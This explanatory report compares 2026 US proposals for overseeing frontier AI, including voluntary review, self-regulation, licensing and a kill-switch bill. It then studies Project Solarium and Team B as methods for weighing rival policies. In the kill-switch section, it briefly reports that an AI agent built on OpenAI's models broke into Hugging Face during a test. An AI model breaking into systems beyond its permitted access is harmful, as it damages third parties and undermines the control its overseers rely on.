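# How governments compare rival AI oversight strategies before choosing one

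## What is being compared: the rival strategies for overseeing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models can write software and find flaws in it, which can help a bank secure its systems or help a thief break into them. During 2026, legislators, officials and the companies themselves offered the United States government several incompatible plans for supervising such models. Most governments have no set procedure for comparing such plans before choosing one. American officials improvised. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), counted two unplanned federal interventions in a single summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

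An oversight strategy is a coherent plan for who supervises frontier AI, with what powers, at what stage and at what cost. A single measure, such as a duty to report accidents, is only part of a strategy, and several rival strategies include that duty.

Anyone comparing oversight strategies before one is adopted has no record for most of them, and so relies on forecasts, analogies with other industries and guesses about how companies will behave. Evaluating a policy after adoption is more reliable, because there is a record of how many companies took part, what the reviewers found and what the scheme cost. But by the time that record exists, the government has hired staff and companies have arranged their business around the rules. The record also cannot show directly what a rejected policy would have done.

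The proposals also draw the edge of the frontier in different places. Under the June 2026 executive order, a classified test of hacking ability decides which models count. A bill now before the House of Representatives uses the amount of computation spent on training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Another House bill looks at money: over $100 million in computing costs to train the system, and at least $500 million in revenue from it the year before. A very large model with modest hacking skills could fall under one bill and escape the order, so two people who both want to "regulate frontier AI" may have different companies in mind. (The vocabulary has shifted too. Since September 29 federal agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", though, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the legal meaning is the same for now.)

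Six strategies account for most of the American debate.

| Strategy | Who supervises | Stage | Binding? | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government review | National security agencies | Before release | No | Early sight of dangerous abilities without a new law | A company can decline |
| Industry-funded self-regulatory organization | A private body under a federal agency | Before release, with some follow-up | Voluntary at first, binding later | Can pay for scarce experts and update tests quickly | Companies fund their own judge |
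| Federal statute built on state laws | A federal testing center and private auditors | Before or after release, depending on the version | Yes, but no power to block a release | One enforceable national rulebook | May wipe out stronger state laws |
| Licensing | A new regulator | Before release | Yes | Can stop a dangerous model | Delay, and tests too weak to carry a legal verdict |
| Deliberate slowing | A government department or a standards body | During development or after an incident | Either | Time for safety work to catch up | Foreign rivals may not slow down |
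| Existing agencies | Consumer-protection and other regulators, and courts | Mostly after harm | Yes | Can start at once | Laws written for other problems |

### Voluntary review and self-regulation

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury and the Departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a two-part review. In the first part, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The second part is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order puts those 30 days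 before release to the trusted partners, which can be well ahead of the public launch, although press accounts, including CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, put them before release in general.

The benchmark covers only hacking, not biological weapons, deception or loss of control. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized the order for what it still allows companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) took the order more seriously because, though formally voluntary, it creates federal benchmarks and a review window where the administration previously had no direct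 part in testing models before deployment.

It is hard to judge from outside how well the scheme works. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29 the White House added a looser, voluntary accord, signed by six companies, that relies on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees instead of government testing. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but it now has target dates. Reuters, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, gave December 31, 2026 for hiring external auditors and January 31, 2027 for the first board reviews.

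On July 14, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement, a self-regulatory organization for AI. Such an organization is funded by industry and writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers this way under the Securities and Exchange Commission. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis's paper, calls for a similar Standards Body for AI, funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would set benchmarks, and any organization whose model passed the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". At first the labs would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model from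 any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

The proposal quickly gained support. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among the endorsers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House accord that followed in September does not include such a body.

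The most careful criticism comes from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who like the general idea. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compared companies that pay for their own evaluators with the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses that problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but they doubted that this is enough, because public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own. They would keep AI companies' money entirely out of the writing of safety standards and spend it on shared testing equipment. Two of their other objections have no counterpart in finance. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets.

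### A federal statute and the state laws beneath it

While federal policymakers argued, California, New York and Illinois passed laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) that require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Two federal proposals start from these laws, and both raise the question of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

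OpenAI published its version, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his order. The blueprint proposes what the company calls reverse federalism, in which states try out the rules, Congress adopts the common core, and the federal law then preempts state laws on the same frontier risks. The core includes risk assessments, annual independent audits, incident reports, security for unreleased models and whistleblower protections. The blueprint would also give permanent legal standing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI has enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

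CAISI could recommend changes, but it could neither approve nor block a model. If it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a young institution should not become a bottleneck. The drawback is that if Congress underfunded CAISI, models would go through by default.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in the same week. As Zweifel-Keegan described it in *A view from DC*, private "Independent Verification Organizations" would audit large developers twice a year. States would license these organizations, and CAISI would oversee them with $100 million a year. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would not require review before release. It would preempt state laws on the development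 of models, though apparently not on their use, for three years.

On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing even the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), replied for the industry with the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict rules settle the rest. Keith (2026) reported all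 three positions in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

CCIA estimates that its approach would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate deserves little weight until someone without a stake reproduces it.

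Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal requirements a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. The full revised text had not been published by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

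### Licensing, slowing and existing law

Under a licensing regime, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it, much as a drug company waits for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lennett (2026) recalled in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some administration officials spoke of an "FDA for AI" before the June order. But both the order and the draft that Trump declined to sign in May ruled it out. The White House had already asked Congress in March not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. Trump said he was worried about the American lead over China.

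The technical objection seems harder to answer. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the science of testing frontier models is not settled, that benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once models master them, and that a certified system may change the following month. These problems complicate any strategy that involves testing, but they are worse for licensing, because whether a company may sell its product depends on the test result. The case for licensing still holds if one thinks a single bad release could do irreversible damage, since no other strategy in the table lets a public regulator refuse every covered release until it is satisfied.

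Deliberate slowing covers two different ideas. One is an emergency brake. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In late November the bill was still in committee. It might not have covered the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others.

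The other idea is to slow development deliberately, before anything goes wrong. Hassabis would let his Standards Body coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough, and he argued that the technology is already advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. But a slowdown that binds only American companies gives foreign competitors time to catch up, and a voluntary one rewards whichever company leaves first.

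Relying on existing agencies requires no new statute, which is much of its appeal to an administration that distrusts new regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a White House task force is studying how far current liability law reaches. Baker Botts reported in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion is fair for any strategy drafted by a large developer. But the FTC mainly asks whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a company can be honest about a dangerous model.

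### Why licensing and voluntary review do not add up

Some parts of the rival plans can be combined. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, includes both private audits and government evaluation. Axios found the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in rough agreement on outside testing and on a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. But the plans differ on how much power that body should have. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, while Hassabis's Standards Body would eventually be able to.

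The problem is clearest when licensing is compared with voluntary review. Voluntary review needed only a presidential order, while licensing would need an act of Congress that creates the power to refuse a license and sets the grounds for refusal, the penalties and a route of appeal. The June order relies on a limited group of cleared specialists who test for one kind of danger. A licensing agency would need examiners for every danger in its statute, plus lawyers and inspectors. It would also need enough of them to meet its deadlines, because each week of backlog would keep a product off the market.

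Voluntary sharing and licensing also affect how open companies are with the government. A developer that shares a model voluntarily expects help in finding its flaws, so it has some reason to be frank. It has less reason when applying for a licence, because any flaw it discloses may become grounds for refusal. A government that runs both schemes on the same model should expect the developer to stop being frank.

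Hassabis's plan avoids part of this problem by starting with voluntary sharing and introducing a compulsory test later. The design is reasonable, but companies that know the voluntary results will shape a compulsory test have a motive to control what they share. Unlike the voluntary phase, the compulsory test also requires a law, and someone has to decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory.

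### Four tasks in any comparison

If a government has to choose, it needs some way of choosing, and any procedure for the purpose has four tasks.

Whoever compares oversight strategies first has to decide which ones to include, whether "do nothing new" is among them, and what "frontier" means for all of them. A federal statute with a preemption ceiling and one with a floor could count as one option or two, and the fight over H.R. 9925 suggests they are two.

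A government comparing these strategies has to build the strongest case for each one. Otherwise, how well an option is argued depends on who happens to want it. OpenAI and Hassabis each wrote a plan for supervising their own industry, and CCIA paid for an estimate. An option without such a sponsor may reach the decision-maker with little argument behind it.

A government has to judge the rival strategies by the same criteria, and preferably set those criteria before anyone knows which strategy they favor. Speed, cost, the power to stop a dangerous release and the risk of capture by industry conflict as criteria, so the weight given to each matters as much as how the strategies score.

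An official must also be obliged to act on the comparison, or at least respond to it. Without that obligation, even an excellent comparison can change nothing.

Governments have used several procedures for such choices in defense, budgets and technology, and each procedure emphasizes a different part of the task. Competing teams work mostly on building the case for each option. A written appraisal focuses on the criteria, while a rule that forces a vote in the legislature only binds the government.

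## Competing teams arguing before the decision-maker: Project Solarium

In a competitive panel, separate teams each build the strongest case for one assigned strategy and present it to the same decision-maker. The usual model is Project Solarium, which President Dwight Eisenhower ordered in May 1953 to settle American strategy toward the Soviet Union. Three teams, mostly of military officers and diplomats, worked in secret at the National War College in Washington for about six weeks. On July 16 each team argued for a different policy before Eisenhower and the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior officials discuss foreign and military policy. At the end of October the council adopted a directive, NSC 162/2, that kept containment, the existing policy of stopping Soviet expansion without attacking the Soviet bloc.

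The exercise is very highly regarded, although few governments have copied it (a cybersecurity commission borrowed the name in 2019). In *Project Solarium*, Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025) credit it with eight strengths and say it arguably helped prevent nuclear war. They are British civil servants who wrote the paper for the Heywood Fellowship, a visiting post at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and they want to pilot the method in Britain. Their detailed account of how the exercise ran mostly agrees with the documents from 1953, but it is too generous in a few places that matter to anyone who wants to copy the method.

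### Setting up the teams

Defense cost $45 billion in 1952, 68 percent of all federal spending, and under the plans Eisenhower inherited, the figure would keep rising. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also faced agencies that disagreed about what American policy should be. According to Smith and colleagues, the two men worked out three alternatives with Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant for national security affairs, and Cutler wrote up the plan on May 9, 1953.

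Cutler separated the people who wrote the questions from the people who answered them. He planned a panel of about five members, which grew to about seven, to draft the terms of reference for each alternative, which are the written instructions that set a team's question, assumptions, powers and deadline. Cutler wanted every team to work through whatever a general would need to know before a campaign, including forces, money, casualties, timetables, relations with allies and what Congress would have to pass. Instructions like these make it harder to win with a slogan, because a team arguing for the liberation of Eastern Europe, for example, had to estimate what that would require.

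The table shows what the three teams, called task forces, had to defend and what they presented. It draws on the summaries in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953), which Lay sent to the council in July after representatives of the teams had approved them.

| | Task Force A: containment | Task Force B: a line in the sand | Task Force C: rollback |
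|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | George Kennan, diplomat | James McCormack, Air Force general and nuclear weapons expert | Richard Conolly, admiral |
| Assigned policy | Stay strong for years, build up allies and exploit Soviet weaknesses without much more risk of general war | Draw a continuous line around the Soviet bloc and answer any military advance across it with general war | Disrupt the Soviet bloc and stir up resistance inside it, at greater risk |
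| View of time | On the West's side | Useful to the West if the threat of general war keeps the peace | On the Soviet side unless the United States acts |
| Cost | About $40 billion a year in the long run, perhaps more | No lower than at present, but steadier | About $60 billion in fiscal 1954 and 1955, under $45 billion by 1958 |
| Allies | Essential partners | Welcome, but without a veto | Likely to object, so the United States would reveal the full plan to them only gradually |

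In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower (1953) asked to borrow high-quality people for the teams and attached a plan with names, a schedule and security rules. The plan gave all three teams the same briefings over two days in May, from the NSC staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department and two boards that dealt with munitions and military research. The teams also shared a small technical staff, including a colonel who advised them on costs. Outside experts called in to answer questions would hear only that they were helping with a War College project. The teams' own cover story was that they were a board reviewing national security education.

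Each team was to rehearse a first version before the panel in mid-June, take criticism, rehearse a second version on June 24 and 25, and be ready for the president from June 28. The work ran late. The three teams held their first joint session on June 26, according to the list of documents in *United States National Security Policy*, part of Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published record of American diplomacy. Eisenhower heard the final versions almost three weeks later.

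### The presentations and the decision

Eisenhower wanted the presentations to start at 8:30 a.m., with two hours for each team and all questions held until 4:30 p.m., as Cutler noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President*. He thought questions after each talk would leave less time for the teams that followed. He also suggested that the teams go over their presentations together beforehand to avoid repeating one another.

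*Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists 60 attendees. Besides the 21 team members, they included the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the budget director, the director of the CIA and the heads of the armed services.

The three cases overlapped more than their labels suggest. Kennan's team defended containment but also wanted to shrink the area under Soviet control, and it described German reunification as a way to achieve the first major rollback in Eastern Europe. McCormack's team presented its line as a support for existing policy and was ready to accept many of the other teams' recommendations. The main disagreement was between Kennan's team and Conolly's. Conolly's team argued that the Soviet Union would never fall apart by itself and "must and can be shaken apart".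 Kennan's team wanted to push Soviet power back to Russia's traditional borders and then wait for the Soviet system to change. It asked what the United States would put in the Soviet government's place if it won a war.

According to Cutler's notes, Eisenhower said after the questions that he had never attended a better or more persuasive staff presentation. He thought the similarities among the three cases mattered more than their differences. In his view, the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. He worried that a government that keeps asking a free people for more than they want to give has to impose more and more controls until it becomes a garrison state. He also pointed out that America's forward bases were on its allies' territory, so the United States needed those allies' support.

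William DeMarco of the Hoover Institution, whom Smith and colleagues quote, describes the same speech as more decisive. In his account, Eisenhower quickly ruled out any policy that could not win the allies' support, cost too much or raised the risk of general war. He kept containment as the basis of his strategy, but paid close attention to Kennan's team on German reunification and rearmament, to McCormack's on using the atomic threat, and to Conolly's on the need to move fast against the communist bloc.

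Conolly's plan would have failed all three tests on his own team's evidence. It needed far more money at first than the other plans, and the team expected the allies to oppose it and admitted that it carried a greater risk of general war.

The tests fit the remarks that Cutler wrote down, but Eisenhower did not reject any alternative in those remarks. The council's only formal decisions that day were to note the presentations and the president's comments and to send the reports to the staff for summarizing. No full record of the discussion has turned up, so Eisenhower may have said more than Cutler recorded. Still, the later schedule suggests that he had not finished deciding. The council took up the summaries on July 30, and some weeks later Cutler listed "Solarium" on the National Security Council's schedule as the business for October 1.

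The NSC Planning Board, a group of officials that Cutler oversaw, drafted the new policy. The council discussed the draft on October 7 and 13, according to the autumn documents in *United States National Security Policy*, and adopted a revised text on October 29. The directive is dated October 30. Smith and colleagues praise the method for going from inception to presidential decision in just over six weeks, but that figure covers only the teams' work. Almost six months passed between Cutler's first memorandum and the council's adoption of the policy.

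### What the design choices contributed

Smith and colleagues list the eight strengths as clarity, a real contest between options, precision, committed teams, pace, same-day presentation, a definite end in a written decision, and candor from people who have a role to play. Some of these are more hopes about the result than features of the design, and the features are easier to check against what happened in 1953.

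Cutler told the teams to prepare their alternatives as an advocate prepares a case for court. Smith and colleagues add that the team leaders personally believed in what they were arguing. A believer is likely to know the best evidence for a position and the strongest objections to it, while someone who thinks an option is foolish may present it badly without meaning to. The claim is well supported for Kennan, who had argued for containment under the previous administration, but much weaker for the other two leaders. Eisenhower's plan named Philip Mosely, who ran Columbia University's Russian Institute, to lead Task Force B, and John J. McCloy to lead Task Force C. Mosely ended up as an ordinary member, and Conolly came from the list of alternates. The plan described the candidates by their expertise, such as Soviet affairs, new weapons or covert operations, and did not mention their opinions.

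By July the members of Task Forces A and C were convinced enough to refuse any compromise between their positions. The organizers may have chosen people who already held those views. Quite possibly, though, the members became convinced during the six weeks they spent building their cases, which would help a government that cannot find seven committed supporters of an unpopular option.

The claim about candor is harder to reconcile with the claim about belief. An assigned role protects someone who argues against official policy, because listeners can assume he is only doing his job. Nobody could have assumed that about Kennan, and the protection probably mattered more for officers on the other teams, who had careers to return to.

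The teams were only partly isolated from each other. Smith and colleagues describe teams that worked apart until they first rehearsed before the council. But Eisenhower's plan called for frequent joint sessions where the teams would exchange ideas and hear about each other's work, and Smith and colleagues include regular joint sessions in their own timeline. Drafting separately helps because teams that negotiate from the first day tend to drift toward a position that nobody strongly objects to. Hearing from rivals later lets a team answer the other side's best argument before the president hears it. In 1953, Kennan's and Conolly's teams did both and still ended as far apart as ever on the main dispute.

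Giving every team the same briefings should mean that a team wins by reasoning better, not by having a secret report. It also helps the decision-maker find the cause of a disagreement. The teams of 1953 had the same intelligence and still disagreed about what the Soviet leaders intended. But part of that question had been settled in advance, because the terms of reference required Task Force A to assume that time could work in the West's favor. Task Force C concluded from its own study that time was working against the West. Whether to wait or to act depends heavily on which of them was right, and the exercise could not settle that because one team had been assigned its answer. Eisenhower could learn what followed from each belief, but he still had to choose between them himself.

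Perhaps the most unusual feature of Project Solarium was that the president and the officials who would have to carry out the policy heard the same arguments on the same day. In the ordinary yearly review of security policy, the agencies fought out their differences in the Planning Board, and the president saw "only the end-result", as Cutler admitted in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. At the Solarium presentations, Eisenhower heard each position from the people who had built it, before a committee could trim it. Hearing the arguments for every position could also make it harder for department heads to go on believing that the other side had no case.

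A short deadline gets a study finished while the question is still open, and it makes it possible to borrow senior people. Cutler saw the drawback firsthand. By the evening of July 16, some team members were tired and had put off other commitments for too long, so when the president wanted more work from them, they were unwilling to do it.

The written directive turned a day of speeches into instructions to departments. In its cover note, the National Security Council (1953) listed the July memorandum on Project Solarium among the references, along with the council's formal action on the presentations, so a reader with the right clearance could have traced the policy back to the contest. Smith and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the directive went out without any reference to Solarium.

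### Did Eisenhower already know the answer?

A skeptic could fairly argue that Eisenhower had made up his mind before the teams presented their cases. Rising defense costs troubled him before the teams met. In March the council was already reviewing the cost of foreign commitments country by country, according to a meeting record at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The three tests that DeMarco reports look like the settled views of a man who had commanded an alliance in a world war, and they are nearly enough on their own to lead to containment. Robert Bowie, the State Department's policy planning director, was in the audience on July 16 and later wrote a history of Eisenhower's strategy with the historian Richard Immerman. According to Bowie, Eisenhower wanted his officials "to hear him say 'this is the way it's going to be.'"

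Eisenhower then asked the teams to hold a mass meeting, agree on the best features of the three presentations, combine them into a single policy and produce an outline of a major plan. His request fits that reading less well, because a president who only needed a show would have had little reason to make it or to be annoyed when the effort failed. Most likely, Eisenhower knew in May what he would not accept and generally preferred containment, but had not worked out what kind he wanted or how much it should rely on nuclear weapons.

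If that is right, the exercise had a gap that its admirers tend to miss, because no team argued for spending less in the next few years, although Eisenhower cared a great deal about cost. Kennan's team expected its program to exceed current budget plans and recommended keeping taxes at their present level or raising them. McCormack's team did not claim that its policy would cut defense spending below present levels. Conolly's team promised savings only after the United States had won the Cold War. All three agreed that defense spending was limited by what the economy could produce, not by the danger of national bankruptcy.

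Yet NSC 162/2 opens by defining the basic problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy, and it calls for deterrence at the lowest feasible cost. Those ideas presumably came from Eisenhower and his budget and treasury officials. The case for cheaper defense therefore became national policy without being challenged as the other ideas had been. A fourth team could have argued for it or, failing that, the panel could have told all three teams how much money they had.

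There is a similar doubt about rollback. Smith and colleagues claim that one benefit of the method is clarity about which options the leader has rejected. But even if Eisenhower rejected rollback, he kept using its tools. The CIA helped to overthrow the government of Iran in August 1953, before the council had seen a draft of the new policy, and did the same in Guatemala in 1954. Conolly's team had recommended eliminating communist footholds in the Western Hemisphere.

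Eisenhower could choose containment and still keep these secret operations without contradicting himself, because Kennan's team had also recommended exploiting the Soviet bloc's weaknesses by covert means. Neither country belonged to the bloc, and when Hungarians rose against Soviet control in 1956, he did not send troops. He had rejected an open-ended campaign to break up the bloc, which carried a risk of war. But an official who heard only that "containment won" would have had a poor idea of what the government was about to do.

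### Bringing the dissenters into line

Another criticism is that Solarium was mainly a way to manage people. Some officials in the new administration wanted a much harder line than Eisenhower did, and a long hearing in front of the president left them with less to complain about. Smith and colleagues themselves list co-opting the main proponents of each view among the method's benefits.

Defenders reply that shared understanding was a purpose of the exercise from the start, so treating it as a hidden motive is odd. Andrew Goodpaster, who served on Conolly's team and later became Eisenhower's staff secretary, recalled that the president wanted to deepen the knowledge of advisers who had little experience of these subjects and to get them past sweeping proposals. Goodpaster thought that once the administration had a single controlling idea, Eisenhower no longer needed to influence every decision.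 Kennan made the more modest claim that the exercise was most useful for communicating the new administration's outlook and prodding many people in the bureaucracy to take a fresh look at their work.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gives some support to this reply. He credits the process with getting the whole government to accept containment, and he judges the resulting strategy coherent and, on balance, good for the country.

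The reply is partly right, because officials who understand why they lost an argument are more useful than officials who merely have orders. But this benefit depends on the decision still being open when the contest begins. An advocate who learns that the president had already decided will feel that his six weeks were wasted, and he may resist the policy more stubbornly than if nobody had consulted him.

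The evidence that Solarium produced a shared understanding is also fairly weak. Much of it comes from participants' recollections, and two of the three, Bowie and Goodpaster, worked for the administration whose methods they were praising. *Solarium at 70* (NDU Press, 2023) connects historians' "discovery" of the project with a broader reappraisal of Eisenhower as president, so writers who already admired his leadership had a reason to admire the exercise.

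The best contemporary evidence comes from the evening of July 16. After Eisenhower left, Cutler asked the teams for the unified policy the president wanted, and they refused. Kennan's and Conolly's teams disagreed most strongly. They told Cutler that they could produce a watered-down compromise but could not really agree to it, because they differed about what the Russians wanted. When Cutler told Eisenhower, the president "seemed very put out" and left it to Cutler to work out what to do.

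This episode is probably the most useful one for anyone designing a similar exercise. The refusal reflects well on the contest, since it means the teams had not softened their cases to please each other or the president. It also counts against the idea that competing teams will reach a consensus if they work near each other for long enough. People who have just spent six weeks building the strongest case for one option are badly placed to merge it with another. Cutler gave that job to the Planning Board instead, with team members on hand to help, and the board took until the autumn.

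Eisenhower had also wanted the teams to consider a version for congressional leaders with the secret parts removed. Conolly answered that he would have to sanitize 90 percent of his presentation, which would remove everything that made it convincing. McCormack had the same problem with his team's basic idea of a line around the Soviet bloc. Eisenhower dropped the plan. Any shared understanding the exercise produced stayed inside the executive branch. Congress, which had to fund the new strategy, did not learn of the exercise until decades later.

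## Second teams and assigned dissent: Team B and the experiments

A government that has an official view can test it by asking outsiders to argue against it. The United States tried this in 1976, when an advisory board persuaded George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, to give outside experts the same secret data on Soviet nuclear forces that his own analysts used. The best-known outside group, usually called Team B, concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The press learned of the exercise by the end of the year, and people still disagree about whether it was a fair test or a political attack.

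### An outside challenge to the official estimate

Each year the American intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated the Soviet threat, and in August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the competitive analysis.

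The board had some reason to complain. In 1966 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 800 and 1,200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, but it had 1,601, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In May 1976 the CIA also doubled its estimate of Soviet defense spending, though not its count of Soviet weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. But the agencies had also overestimated Soviet forces in the past. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. A team chosen to correct the latest error could easily push the estimate too far the other way.

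Leo Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* set out the ground rules, and Bush approved the draft with the words "Let her fly!!" The agencies' own analysts, the A Team, would write the estimate as usual. Three B Teams would each take one disputed subject, with the same deadline and access to all the A Team's information. Both sides would then exchange drafts and meet. The meetings were meant to make each side defend its evidence before people who knew the subject equally well, and Cherne insisted that they should not aim at compromise or consensus. Afterwards both sides could revise their drafts and comment on each other's in writing, and the heads of the intelligence agencies would discuss the whole package. Bush would issue the official estimate, and selected readers would also get a separate volume of the B Teams' papers.

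On paper, these rules were at least as good as Project Solarium's in 1953. They gave each side the right to reply in writing, which Solarium's three task forces never had.

Two of the B Teams worked on technical questions. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the other studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found these teams' discussions with the analysts the most rewarding, with give-and-take on both sides. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B," caused the trouble.

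### How Team B reached its conclusions

Cherne's rules called for experts without specifying what opinions they should hold. But Team B acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976, later released by the CIA), that the organizers had "deliberately selected" its members from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general; Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator; and Paul Wolfowitz, who worked for the government's arms control agency.

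The team's question was slanted the same way. The team had to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates suggested, and nobody had to do the same for the view that the estimates exaggerated the threat.

At their first meeting, on August 18, the members agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions and that they would produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They did not plan to hear from outside experts until mid-September. But a week later Pipes told the team that it should first see whether the data allowed a different estimate, and make as strong a case as possible only if they did. Most members could spare one to three days a week. The team admitted that its twelve weeks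 were too short and that the report was flawed as a result.

Team B mainly criticized the analysts for "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. American strategists mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union was building missiles to deter an attack. The team thought the analysts relied too heavily on what satellites and sensors could count and neglected what Soviet officers wrote about war. It also objected that they judged each weapons program separately, which made every program look minor, and didn't consider the programs together.

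These are sensible criticisms of method, but Team B's own conclusions went much further. It found that the Soviet Union was unwaveringly committed to global hegemony and that its leaders seemed to have concluded that "nuclear war could be fought and won". It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

When the two sides met, the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face well-known and articulate opponents, and the two sides discussed the larger issues very little. By December, Team B was discussing how to get its work to a wider audience. CIA minutes of December 2 show that after an official refused to declassify the report, Pipes meant to press the advisory board to distribute it as widely as possible. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team.

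Bush and Cherne had both ordered that the matter be kept secret, but details leaked. A New York Times article on December 26 claimed that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", which the Senate committee called incorrect. Nobody established who had talked to the press.

### What later evidence showed

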